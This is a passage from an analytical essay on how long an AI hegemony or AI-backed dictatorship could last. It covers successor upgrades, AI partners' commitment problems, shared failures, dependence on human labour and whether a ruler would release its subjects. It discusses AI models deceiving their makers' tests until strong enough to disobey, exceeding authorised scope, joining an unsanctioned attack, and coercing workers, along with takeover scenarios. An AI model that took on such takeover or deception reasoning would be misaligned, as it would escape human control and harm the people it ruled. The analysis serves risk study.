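Primogeniture might have been a result of stability rather than a cause, if secure kings were the ones able to introduce it. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore also compared periods within states that changed their succession rules. The risk of overthrow was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. This comparison rules out fixed differences between countries as the explanation, but a state could still have become more stable shortly before it changed its rules.

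A later study of 28 European states used monarchs' natural deaths to separate the effect of a succession from the effect of the unrest that often causes one. Successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, and hereditary rules reduced it. The study's abstract appears in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020), on Ken Opalo's blog. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises similar findings for 27 monarchies.

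Poland elected its kings until its neighbours conquered it. Its constitution of May 1791 would have made the throne hereditary, but the conquest came before the new rule could take effect. According to Kokkonen and Sundell, all 11 states that never adopted primogeniture lost their independence by 1800, compared with 9 of the 19 that practised it throughout, and only one of those nine fell to conquest. They call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that a poor rule of succession can lead a state to lose its independence. That loss helps the state's subjects only if no other conqueror takes over.

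Modern dictatorships usually survive the death of a dictator. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place through the following year in 87% of cases, according to a university press release, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). Good Authority reports that coups occurred in only 6% of the years in which a leader died in office, compared with 32% when leaders left in other ways. Regimes built around one person are more fragile, but an expert interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) says that even they survive the leader's death about 80% of the time. The people around a dead dictator usually want to keep their positions, which gives them a strong reason to agree quickly on a replacement.

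These figures measure whether regimes survive, whereas Caplan's argument is about how they behave. Three Soviet leaders died in office between 1982 and 1985, and statistics like these would show continuity because the regime survived each death. But the last death brought Gorbachev to power, and the Baltic states were independent six and a half years later. Good Authority says the pattern of stability also holds over five years, which would still be too short to include the Soviet collapse.

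Later work gives Caplan some support. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) looked at authoritarian leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years and left power after the Cold War. Democracy followed in only 24% of cases, and in 8% when the leader was at least 65 and had concentrated power in his own hands. But repression tended to ease in the five years after the leader left. They suggest this may partly be a return to normal, because long-serving rulers usually become more repressive towards the end.

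Ageing seems to have little effect on how long the average dictator stays in power. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* cites a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which estimated that dictators would rule only about four years longer if they did not age. This appears to contradict Caplan, but the estimate depends on how often dictators lose power for other reasons.

Suppose that old age would kill a dictator 30 years after he takes power, and that he also faces a constant 5% annual risk of removal by a coup, revolt or invasion. He would rule for about 15.5 years on average, or 20 if he did not age. The difference is close to Sandberg's four years. Now suppose that AI guards and surveillance cut that risk to 0.1% a year. He would rule for almost 30 years on average, or 1,000 if he did not age. Ageing does little to shorten most dictators' rule because something else often removes them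 first. If a regime had eliminated its rivals, ageing could become the main limit on its ruler's time in power.

### A ruler that can be copied

An AI system would not have this limit. It does not age, and if it has copies in many places, no single accident or assassination can end it. Like MacAskill's hegemon, a dictator could leave an AI system in charge after his death, as 80,000 Hours points out.

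Until then, an AI-backed human regime would still have human successions. AI soldiers would not look for a new patron when the old ruler fell ill, but they would need to know whose orders to obey after his death. A dispute over who commands them could be more dangerous than a dispute among courtiers, because the winner would get the whole army at once.

An AI hegemony that only ever copied itself would have little trouble with either of the problems that Kokkonen and Sundell describe. Any copy could take over from any other, so there would be no uncertainty about the heir, and a copy that shared the original's goal of, say, peace in Europe would gain nothing by overthrowing it. But copies could come into conflict if their goal referred to themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that this could happen with copies of a human brain, because each would want its own happiness. An AI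 system that wanted to stay in charge could have the same difficulty, because two copies that each wanted to be the one in command could not both succeed.

### Why a more capable heir is dangerous

An AI hegemony can get more work done with more copies of its model and faster chips, but it may eventually need a model that can solve problems the current one cannot. It would then have to retrain the current model or build a successor.

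The successor would be of limited use without the power to design factories, run weapons or manage other systems, and the old system has to rely on work that it may not fully understand. If the successor is much more capable, the old system may soon be unable to take that power back. Each upgrade therefore transfers power, even without a formal handover.

Human rulers have found it difficult to hand over their office while keeping control. Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up the presidency of Kazakhstan in 2019, after 29 years, to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. He remained the most powerful person in the country as chairman of its Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev removed him from that post and arrested the intelligence chief, who was close to Nazarbayev. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that the Kazakh elite then hurried to declare their loyalty to Tokayev.

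An AI ruler that never died would make the crown-prince problem worse in one respect. Primogeniture worked because a prince could expect to inherit if he waited. A successor system that wanted power for its own goals might never get it unless the old system chose to hand it over, so its only reason to wait would be the chance of a better moment to seize it.

The risk also accumulates over repeated upgrades. If each upgrade has a 99% chance of preserving the hegemony's goals, independently of the others, the chance that the goals survive 100 upgrades is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per upgrade, it is about 90%. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic, because a hegemony could learn from each upgrade, or too optimistic, because a method that worked on weaker systems could fail on all the stronger ones.

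Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people who wanted to preserve their values might accept an AI system that shared them only approximately, because one imperfect transfer to a system that never needed to make another could still be better than an imperfect transfer to every new human generation. This advantage shrinks if the AI system also has to hand over to a successor every few years.

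### Could a misaligned AI align its successors?

The case for stable institutions in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that their founders have solved alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A misaligned AI hegemony would begin without a solution. It would have to build a system more capable than itself, perhaps using the methods that had failed its own makers, and ensure that the new system pursued the goals it intended.

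An AI hegemon would have an unusual reason to worry about its successor. If it had behaved well in its makers' tests until it was strong enough to disobey its makers, it would know from its own history that such tests can fail. Knowing how it had passed might help it write better tests, but a more capable successor might find ways to pass those too.

The simplest reply is that the hegemony could stop upgrading its ruling system. If roughly human-level AI is enough for a stable regime, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think, a hegemony that was already dominant could do this and still improve its factories, robots and chips. It would lose whatever a smarter system could have achieved, but it could accept that if it cared mostly about staying in power.

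This option is less attractive earlier. An AI system that still faces competing systems, or humans training new ones, may have to upgrade quickly or be overtaken. The most dangerous successions would then come before the hegemony was secure or soon after.

A second reply is that the hegemony could get much of what it wanted from copies. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million years of human work in one year. They could use that labour to study a successor before giving it any power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue that a dominant human institution does not need its aligned systems to compete with unaligned ones, so it can use very slow and expensive methods, such as working out in detail how a system thinks. Human developers have commercial rivals, so they cannot easily spend 50 years examining one model.

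The labour might well be enough, but extra labour helps most when the workers can tell a good solution from a bad one. If all the copies shared a blind spot, extra labour would fail, just as a majority vote would.

The hegemony's goals would also affect how hard it was to build a successor that shared them. Making a successor pursue something simple and measurable might be much easier than giving it the full range of human values. If the ruling system's goals were a jumble of habits from training, it might not be able to state them well enough to pass them on. It could still accept a successor with similar goals if it did not care about the differences.

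### What current models show

AI systems can already pass traits to other systems without anyone intending it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on these sequences, which contained no references to owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. A misaligned model passed on some of its harmful tendencies in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

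Training a successor on the old system's output could help an AI hegemony preserve its character, since the successor might pick up traits that nobody had managed to write down. But it could also pick up faults that the old system had not detected. In experiments, the effect largely disappeared when the two models did not start from the same base model. A hegemony therefore could not rely on it when switching to a new design, which is when it would most need a reliable way to pass on its goals.

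The reply about labour has some support too. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had repaired alignment failures. A hegemony could run far more such researchers than any company does now. But researchers can only repair failures that someone has recognised, and a successor that behaved well until it held power would show no failure for them to repair before then.

AI systems are also doing more of the work of building the next generation. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and humans still supervised the work. The figure is little evidence of whether AI systems could choose a successor's goals and ensure that the successor kept them.

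OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra shows that human developers who succeed with one version can't be sure the next will be acceptable. OpenAI started to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release the newer model in October. It shelved that release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters report on a Wall Street Journal article. But OpenAI found the problem while it could still hold the model back. An AI hegemony could also test a successor before releasing it, and would have less reason to take a risk because it would have no customers waiting or competitors to beat.

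All of this evidence comes from systems that humans train and supervise. It makes a failed succession plausible, especially if a hegemony keeps changing designs, but it gives no way to estimate how often one would happen.

### What a failed succession would mean for humans

A successor system that escaped the old system's control would not necessarily free anyone. If it took over quickly, humans would have a new ruler with different goals and at least as much power, as the Egyptians did when Alexander took Egypt from the Persians. Humans would have a chance to free themselves only if the two systems damaged each other badly enough to lose control of some territory, and people there survived the fighting.

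The chance of recovery depends heavily on how often the hegemony upgrades. Suppose each upgrade has a 1% chance of failing, and one failure in ten gives people an opening they can use. With an upgrade every ten years, the chance of an opening is 0.01% a year, and a people that remains able to recover for 300 years on average would have about a 3% chance of recovering in time. With an upgrade every year at the same odds, it would have about a 23% chance, although smaller, more frequent changes might each be safer. A hegemony that stopped upgrading would eliminate these openings, and it could stop without falling behind once it had no rivals left.

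## With no rival state left, what could still break an AI hegemony?

A regime can have loyal officials and an orderly succession and still lose a war. Foreign rule over Poland and Korea ended when the ruling powers were defeated in war. Hitler's Reich, which he meant to last a thousand years, fell after twelve. The Aztec empire had stood for about a century when Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the Reich and the Aztec empire as examples of foreign intervention.

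A rival can also weaken a regime without fighting it. Caplan thought the example of freer countries made some future Soviet leaders lose faith, and The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, makes a similar argument about ordinary subjects. It adds that a world government would leave people with nowhere to emigrate. Conquered peoples have used exile to organize. Dmowski's committee worked in Paris and the Korean Provisional Government in Shanghai, and neither could have worked openly at home.

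An AI hegemony would escape these dangers only if it were both global and united. A strong country left outside could attack the hegemony, arm its subjects or take in exiles. A new rival could also appear later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant regime would need to stop others from building comparable forces or weapons of mass destruction. It might also have to stop people from leaving for unclaimed parts of space, where a colony could grow strong enough to threaten it. An alien civilisation might be even stronger, but they cite models in which first contact is billions of years away, far too late to help a conquered people that can hold out for a few centuries.

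No past empire was global, so the lifespans of past empires are a poor guide to how long a regime without outside rivals would last.

### Several rulers on one planet

An AI hegemony could consist of several AI systems, each with its own factories and weapons. These systems could fight each other even though no outsider could defeat them.

The Poles had several rulers of this kind. Russia, Prussia and Austria cooperated against Polish independence for most of the century before 1914, when they went to war with one another. Their partnership had weakened well before then. Germany let its last treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, and by 1894 Russia had allied with France. Russia's army and railways later grew so quickly that some German generals wanted to fight before Russia became too strong. Germany's war plan also required it to beat France before Russia could fully mobilise.

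A war between rulers does not necessarily free the people they rule. Prussia and Austria both held Polish land when they fought in 1866, but Prussia won within seven weeks and Poland stayed partitioned. World War I freed Poland only because outside countries defeated Germany after it had beaten Russia.

If AI systems ruled the whole world between them and fought each other, there would be no outside enemy to defeat the winner. Humans would have a chance to regain power only if the war crippled every side. The AI systems would also have less reason to compete for human support. The empires that ruled Poland made offers to the Poles during the First World War partly because they needed soldiers, and AI systems with robot armies would not need human soldiers.

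### What could hold AI partners together

Suppose two equally strong AI systems evenly split a world worth 100 units, and a war between them would destroy 20. Each would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so war is worth an average of 40 units to each. Both do better by staying at peace and keeping 50 units each.

Now suppose one of them is growing faster and will eventually be strong enough to reduce the other's share to 30. The slower one does better by attacking now, while its chances are still even. A guarantee of 45 units would prevent the war, and the faster one would gladly give it, since it would keep 55. But once it was stronger, it could break its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

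AI might make agreements between rivals enforceable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that parties who disagree could jointly build AI systems whose goal is to uphold a compromise, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. MacAskill describes a version for two countries, in which each makes all its military and police AI obey a treaty and lets the other verify this. He thinks this would be possible in principle if people learned to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. Both countries would often want such a treaty because it would spare them the damage of conflict, and two ruling AI systems would have the same reason to want one.

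A jointly built enforcer would have to be stronger than either partner, or the stronger partner could ignore it. But an enforcer that strong would in effect be the new ruler. The partners could accept this openly and replace themselves with a single successor that pursued both their goals in agreed proportions. They would then have no reason to fight, and their subjects would have one ruler instead of two. Building the successor would be the hard part, because each partner would have to make sure that the other had not secretly biased it in its own favor.

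AI systems could also inspect each other's code. Game theorists have shown that this can make cooperation rational even between strangers who meet only once. Suppose each side submits a program with the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". Both programs then cooperate, and neither side can gain by changing its own, because any change makes the other program defect.

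*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews this research and calls the early designs brittle because they depend on exact matches. Two partners could want the same deal and miss it because one had rewritten a single line of its code. Newer designs let a system simulate its partner before deciding, which can build trust but can also make new threats possible. Modern AI systems are also much harder to read than short programs. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, so a partner could have a complete copy of one and still not know what it would do in a crisis.

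Partners might also keep the peace because neither could conquer the other. MacAskill points out that past inventions such as castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. But he thinks advanced technology could make defence permanently easier than attack, especially between star systems. The original division of territory might then last indefinitely. This would be bad for subject peoples, who would start with no territory to defend and could not expect their rulers to destroy each other. If they did gain some territory, though, the same technology might help them keep it.

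### What could drive them apart

Faster growth would make a balance of power harder to maintain. If two partners start with equal economies, and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 9%, the first takes about 76 years to become twice as large as the second. If AI raises those rates to 100% and 90%, it takes less than 14 years. MacAskill expects growth to keep accelerating during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, so that even a small lead could soon become decisive.

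Partners could agree to grow at the same pace, but they would have to check that neither was cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys ways to do this, but warns that better algorithms could make verification much harder and that its methods are unlikely to be robust to superintelligent AI. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, but a partner that discovers a better algorithm gets more out of both and may look no different from outside. AI inspectors would probably notice more than human ones, but they would be inspecting systems about as capable as themselves.

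*Demonstrating Restraint* describes how difficult it is to steer AI behaviour, so even a sincere partner could write the treaty into all its weapons and still be unsure that they would comply with it.

The danger of this distrust would depend on what a surprise attack could achieve. A system with copies in hundreds of places could survive most attacks and strike back, so attacking it first would gain little. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would probably cause conflict between countries, but that leaders who understood the danger might hold back. The same fear could restrain AI partners, as long as each expected the other to survive a first strike. A cyberattack that could disable every copy at once would remove that restraint.

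AI systems that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that they could use this ability for extortion and brinkmanship. For example, one partner might program its weapons to destroy a shared power grid unless it received half of the other's chips, and make the order impossible to cancel. If the other partner had already committed itself to ignoring all threats, both would lose the grid. Human leaders who make such threats can usually still back down.

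An uneasy partnership could therefore last for centuries and then break up, as the one between Poland's rulers did, but this does not seem the most likely outcome. Partners would have good reason to make binding treaties early, before one outgrew the other, and would soon have reason to fight if they could not make them. A conquered people would probably know within a few decades whether its rulers were going to fall out.

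### How well current AI agents cooperate

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does worse if all are selfish. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. When the models played only once, they consistently defected.

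The researchers then added arrangements that should reward cooperation. Contracts and mediators worked best. A contract might require anyone who defects against a cooperator to give them 2 points. The defector ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who lets it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance.

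Playing repeatedly also helped, but much less when the models kept meeting different players. With these payoffs, a player who expects the other to defect forever after a single betrayal should cooperate if the chance of another round is at least 50%. Two AI systems ruling the world together would expect to deal with each other for a long time, which favours cooperation. But major upgrades might make each of them, in effect, a new player. A successful first strike also removes the reason to cooperate, because the destroyed system cannot retaliate.

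Contracts and mediators worked in the experiment because the game's software enforced them, whereas rulers with nobody above them would have to build their own enforcer.

Without any of this, even copies of a single model do not always cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of the same model in a simulated company where each held information that the others needed. The copies lost nothing by sharing it and were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Copies of Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a perfectly cooperative group would have. Copies of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, and those of the smaller o3-mini 50%.

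To find out why, the researchers automated each half of the exchange in turn. o3 reached 95% when software answered every request for information, but 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. So o3 could do the work but often did not share what it knew. Small bonuses for sharing improved the results of models with this problem. The eight models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. They also got their shared goal from an instruction, whereas copies running a hegemony might have acquired theirs in training. Still, running the same model was not enough to make the agents cooperate fully.

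AI agents can also cooperate when nobody wants them to. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned attack on another company. The evaluation organisation METR conducted the inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI will escape the control of every government that relies on it, and that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" as democracies. One of his examples is AI agents that run on blockchains, shared records kept by many computers without a central operator. These agents can manage money and computing power on their own. He compares the spread of autonomous AI to market crashes and air pollution, which even the most autocratic government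 cannot stop at its borders. The more deeply a state builds AI into its army, police and tax office, the harder the AI is to remove.

If Veitch is right, an AI-backed human regime would be less secure than it looked. The case for its stability depends on its AI systems staying loyal, and he argues that governments will adopt systems they cannot control. But he focuses mostly on the limits of law, and a dictatorship that cannot prosecute an AI agent may still be able to find the computers it runs on and cut off their power. Veitch also blames economic competition for much of the haste in adopting AI, and a global regime without competitors could be more careful. If the regime did lose control, its subjects would not necessarily gain, because power might pass to the AI systems, turning the regime into an AI hegemony.

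### Disasters, and flaws that every copy shares

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a disaster would have to be worldwide to destroy a well-prepared AI regime. The regime would keep, at many sites, copies of its software and records and the means to rebuild. If an earthquake destroyed one site, the regime would replace it from the others.

A natural disaster large enough to break an AI hegemony is unlikely. Toby Ord estimates about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that a natural disaster will cause human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. That is about 0.0001% a year, or 0.1% over 1,000 years. An AI hegemony would probably face less risk, since germs could not infect it. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years and kills crops. AI systems could get through those years on nuclear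 power or stored fuel. Their human subjects would starve, so they would be in a very poor position to use the disaster to regain their independence.

Solar storms would be harder on machines than on people. The sun sometimes ejects charged particles that disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive currents through long power lines. In March 1989 a solar storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. A much larger one could damage grids on several continents, so copies of an AI in many places might lose power at once. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra of METR, lists these storms among the threats that AI systems living without humans might have to guard against. The systems could prepare with spare transformers, local power plants and enough warning to disconnect vulnerable lines. The danger would be greatest for a new hegemony that still relied on human-built grids.

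Copies of its ruling system protect a regime only against causes that do not destroy them all at once. Suppose a hegemony keeps ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of loss in any year, and replaces lost copies every year. The chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01^10, or 10^−20. Over a million years, it is about 10^−14.

Now suppose that all ten copies also share a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of destroying them together. The chance that this happens within 1,000 years is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or 9.5%, and keeping more copies would not reduce it. To have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime can bear a total annual risk of at most 0.0105%, and this flaw alone accounts for 0.01%.

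The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption, but a small shared risk would be enough to produce it. If each copy had a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and one in a hundred of the events that could destroy a copy destroyed them all, the yearly risk of losing every copy would be 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. Shared flaws already cause worldwide failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, including machines in airports, banks and hospitals around the world. Being far apart didn't protect them, because they were all running the same software.

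Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that large-scale errors may not be independent. Their main uncertainty about a dominant regime's defences is cybersecurity, since some attacks might cause worldwide damage only if power is so centralised. A hidden flaw might stay harmless for centuries if nobody looked for it, but a partner planning a first strike would have a strong reason to look.

A hegemony could reduce the risk of total failure by using several different designs. If two designs each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing totally in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in 100 million. But systems with different designs may interpret the regime's goals differently, and each would have to be strong enough to carry on alone, so they might one day fight each other. Identical copies avoid that danger but share every weakness.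 A hegemony could instead keep the second design switched off in storage, but this would help only if it trusted that design enough to switch it on.

### Electricity, chips and human labour

An AI system could copy itself to every continent and still depend on a few places for the chips it runs on. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Much of the high-purity quartz used in chipmaking comes from one small town in North Carolina, where a hurricane briefly stopped the mines in 2024.

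An AI system could keep running for years after losing its chip factories. If 10% of its working chips failed each year and it could not replace them, just under half would still work after seven years. It could use that time to rebuild the factories, if it had the workers and expertise. But if it lost its electricity supply, it would stop as soon as its batteries and fuel ran out.

Humans run today's power plants and chip factories, so AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed everyone in something like the current world would probably doom itself too. How long this will remain true is disputed. In January 2026, *Planned Obsolescence* proposed a milestone called a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. Cotra thought AI might reach this milestone within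 five years and more likely than not would within ten.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it will take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the debate, he had seen delivery robots working well on a university campus, but by the time of the debate they were still not everywhere. Humanoid robots have a harder job, and they lack the human hand's sense of touch. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week is also not much use. He also expects specialised machines to do most of a job while humans do the last 1%, and that 1%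 is spread across every mine, telephone pole and crawl space in the world.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so better AI could make existing designs far more useful. She also mentioned that highly capable AI might invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doubted this would happen quickly.

They also disagreed about chip factories. Lee said that if everyone in the industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who look after particular machines. Cotra replied that companies have strong financial reasons to train AI on this knowledge, and a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories, where demand is enormous, than for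 the thousands of minor suppliers that few people are in a hurry to automate.

Neither thinks AI is close to self-sufficiency now. Cotra guessed that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, though she said she did not know the number and wanted someone to work it out. That many workers, spread across many countries, would be hard to replace if they stopped work together. Once a few thousand were enough, an AI system could more easily bribe or coerce them, or find willing helpers.

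An AI system might take control long before it stopped needing people. Lee can imagine AI making all the important decisions, and humans with cameras and earpieces carrying them out, a decade or more before robots could replace those humans, although he hopes people would refuse. Cotra also considers it plausible that AI could keep firm control of the world while still depending on human labour. Past rulers have kept control of people whose labour they needed, as Japan did when it forced Koreans to work during the Second World War.

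If AI hegemony begins only when humans hold nothing the AI needs, a regime that still depends on humans is not yet a hegemony. Its subjects could use that dependence to put pressure on it until it no longer needed them. That might happen by the mid-2030s on Cotra's forecast, but might not happen until the 2070s on Lee's. A ruling AI could bring either date forward by putting the world's resources into robots and chip factories, and it would have a strong reason to do so.

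## Could an AI hegemony change its mind and let people go?

Twentieth-century empires gave up a good deal of territory that they could have held for some years longer, as Gorbachev probably could have held the Baltic states. They did so because the burdens of holding on outweighed the benefits, because the rulers' values had changed, or because opinion abroad had made staying harder. An AI hegemony that no rival could defeat might still let people go for one of these reasons.

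### Why empires left Algeria, India and Indonesia

By 1960 the French army had beaten most of the armed bands fighting for Algerian independence. President Charles de Gaulle decided to withdraw from Algeria anyway, and told a press conference in April 1961 that it cost France more than it brought in. Algeria became independent in 1962.

Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues (2024), in *Colonialism on the Cheap*, used budget archives to work out what the empire cost French taxpayers. Public spending on it was about 0.6% of French GDP between 1920 and 1939, then 3.2% between 1946 and 1962, mostly because of the wars of independence in Indochina and Algeria. So the people France ruled imposed much of the cost that helped persuade it to leave.

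Cost does not explain everything France did, though. Huillery (2014) calculated in *The Black Man's Burden* that French West Africa took only 0.29% of French public spending, yet France let nearly all of it go in 1960, two years before Algeria. French officials did fear that the cost would rise, because African workers were demanding the same wages and benefits as French ones.

India is the usual example of an empire giving up a colony because its values changed. Winston Churchill had spent years opposing Indian self-government. In 1945 his government lost power to the Labour Party, which had long favoured self-government, and India became independent in 1947. But Britain was deep in debt, and Indian sailors had mutinied in 1946. *Tories and Commonwealth*, a partisan essay from 1960, argues that Britain could not have held India. If so, Labour's convictions probably affected when and how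 Britain left more than whether it did.

The Netherlands left Indonesia largely because of pressure from abroad. In December 1948 Dutch troops captured the Indonesian republic's capital and most of its leaders. The UN Security Council demanded their release, and members of the US Congress threatened to cut off the Marshall aid helping to rebuild the Netherlands. Indonesian guerrillas had also made the countryside hard to hold, and the Dutch transferred sovereignty a year later.

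Historians have found all three reasons in Algeria. Turpin's *La France et ses colonies* (2020) says de Gaulle always judged colonisation by France's interests and was neither its champion nor its opponent. Durez argues that he was adapting to international pressure. *Guerre française en Algérie* treats the decision as part of a wider change in French awareness, which de Gaulle represented more than he started. People at the time mixed the reasons too. In April 1961 the *Communiqué du Bureau National* of the PSU, a small left-wing party, condemned the war as a violation of both national interest and national duty.

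In January 1957 Britain's new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked for "something like a profit and loss account" for each colony, to be weighed against political and strategic considerations. His officials found the economic gains and losses fairly evenly matched. According to BDEEP, a series of published British documents on the end of empire, their response put any faster transfer of power on hold for two years. After Macmillan won the election of October 1959, the colonial empire broke up very quickly. Watts, in *The 'Wind of Change'*, attributes the timing partly to African nationalism and a hostile international climate, and notes that historians still disagree about how much each cause mattered.

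If Britain's gains and losses from staying were nearly equal, conviction and foreign opinion could decide whether it left. They could also sway an AI hegemony, which might gain very little from ruling humans.

### Control would be cheap, and so would freedom

Algerians could make French rule hard to sustain because they could fight. People under an AI hegemony, by definition, could not fight effectively, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that a dominant regime could watch everyone with few resources. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that a ruler with advanced technology could design new people, including biological children, to approve of the regime. These people would not ask to leave, so the regime would not need to watch them.

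Humans would be of little use to an AI hegemony that could do all its own work. An empire that gave up a colony lost taxes, soldiers and markets, but an AI hegemony that let people go would lose only the land and energy they used, plus whatever safety it gained from controlling them.

The land and energy people need would soon be a small part of what the hegemony had. If its economy started at the size of today's world economy and grew by 30% a year, it would be a thousand times larger after a little over 26 years, and humans living as they do now would need about 0.1% of it. If the hegemony spread through the solar system, the share could be far smaller, since the Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light.

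The hegemony could lose much more by making itself less safe. Suppose, for illustration, that full independence would let humans build their own armies and AI systems, and that this gave it a 1% chance of eventually losing everything. The expected loss from independence would then be about 1.1% of all it has, including 1% from this risk. If it let people govern themselves but kept them from building weapons or rival AI, and this cut the risk to 0.01%, the expected loss would fall to 0.11%. A hegemony that valued human self-rule as much as 0.5% of its resources would grant limited autonomy but refuse full independence.

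Even 0.11% is too much for a system that places no value on human freedom. The builders of the Kariba Dam had no quarrel with the Tonga people, but in the 1950s they moved about 57,000 of them off their land beside the Zambezi to make way for a reservoir. An indifferent AI might treat people the same way whenever it had a use for the land. It would leave them alone only while that was easier than ruling, moving or killing them, so its indifference would offer no lasting protection.

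### Why a ruler would protect its goals

Whether an AI hegemony would make a small sacrifice to let people go depends on its goals, and it would usually have a reason to keep those goals from changing.

Suppose an AI system wants to build as many computers as possible and is deciding whether to study ethics. If there is a 10% chance that the study would persuade it to free its human subjects, and freeing them would mean 0.1% fewer computers, then that possibility reduces the expected number of computers by 0.01%. The system doesn't yet have the kinder goal it might adopt, so that goal gives it no reason to study ethics. It will do so only if it expects to learn something useful for building computers.

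The argument applies to kind goals as well as cruel ones. MacAskill observes that staying in power helps a ruler protect whatever they value, and that failing to entrench one's values can even look morally reckless, since fascists might take over later. He also describes self-protecting preferences. For example, a follower who could edit their own mind might give themselves a desire to obey a religious teacher and a desire to keep that desire.

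The barrier is much weaker for an agent that wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will agree about morality, illustrates the difference with the example of Alice, who helps the poor. If she simply wants to help them, proof that something else was better would not change her behaviour. It would if she helps them because she thinks it is the best thing to do, and she would then have a reason to look for such proof. An AI hegemony with this second kind of motive could change its mind without abandoning its goal.

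The essay describes people today as closer to the first Alice. They mostly want more of the things they like, including their own power. Human developers might deliberately give an AI system an open-ended wish to do right, but a misaligned AI would have one only by luck.

### Could reflection lead an AI to let people go?

Perhaps any sufficiently intelligent mind would eventually reach similar moral conclusions, including that it should not rule people against their will. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the Forethought essay believed that, under the right conditions, even a global dictator would work out what makes a future valuable and bring about such a future.

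There is a reasonable case that an AI hegemony could change its mind and let people go. Many moral disputes are really about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia. Others come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. Advanced AI could settle many of these disputes. It could also simulate billions of processes of reflection for each person, from different starting points, each equivalent to millions of years of thought.

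The essay's objection depends on whether there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, as moral realists believe. If there are, intelligent minds might discover them and still not act on them, just as many people think they ought to give more to charity but don't. Some philosophers hold that sincerely believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. A ruler who expected this could avoid learning moral truths that might lead it to give up power. Other philosophers think a person can believe an act is wrong and not care. If they are right, a ruler might know it ought to free its subjects and still keep them.

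If there are no such facts, different minds need not converge on the same moral views. Two people who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Similarly, moral views that look alike today could end up very different after a million years of thought.

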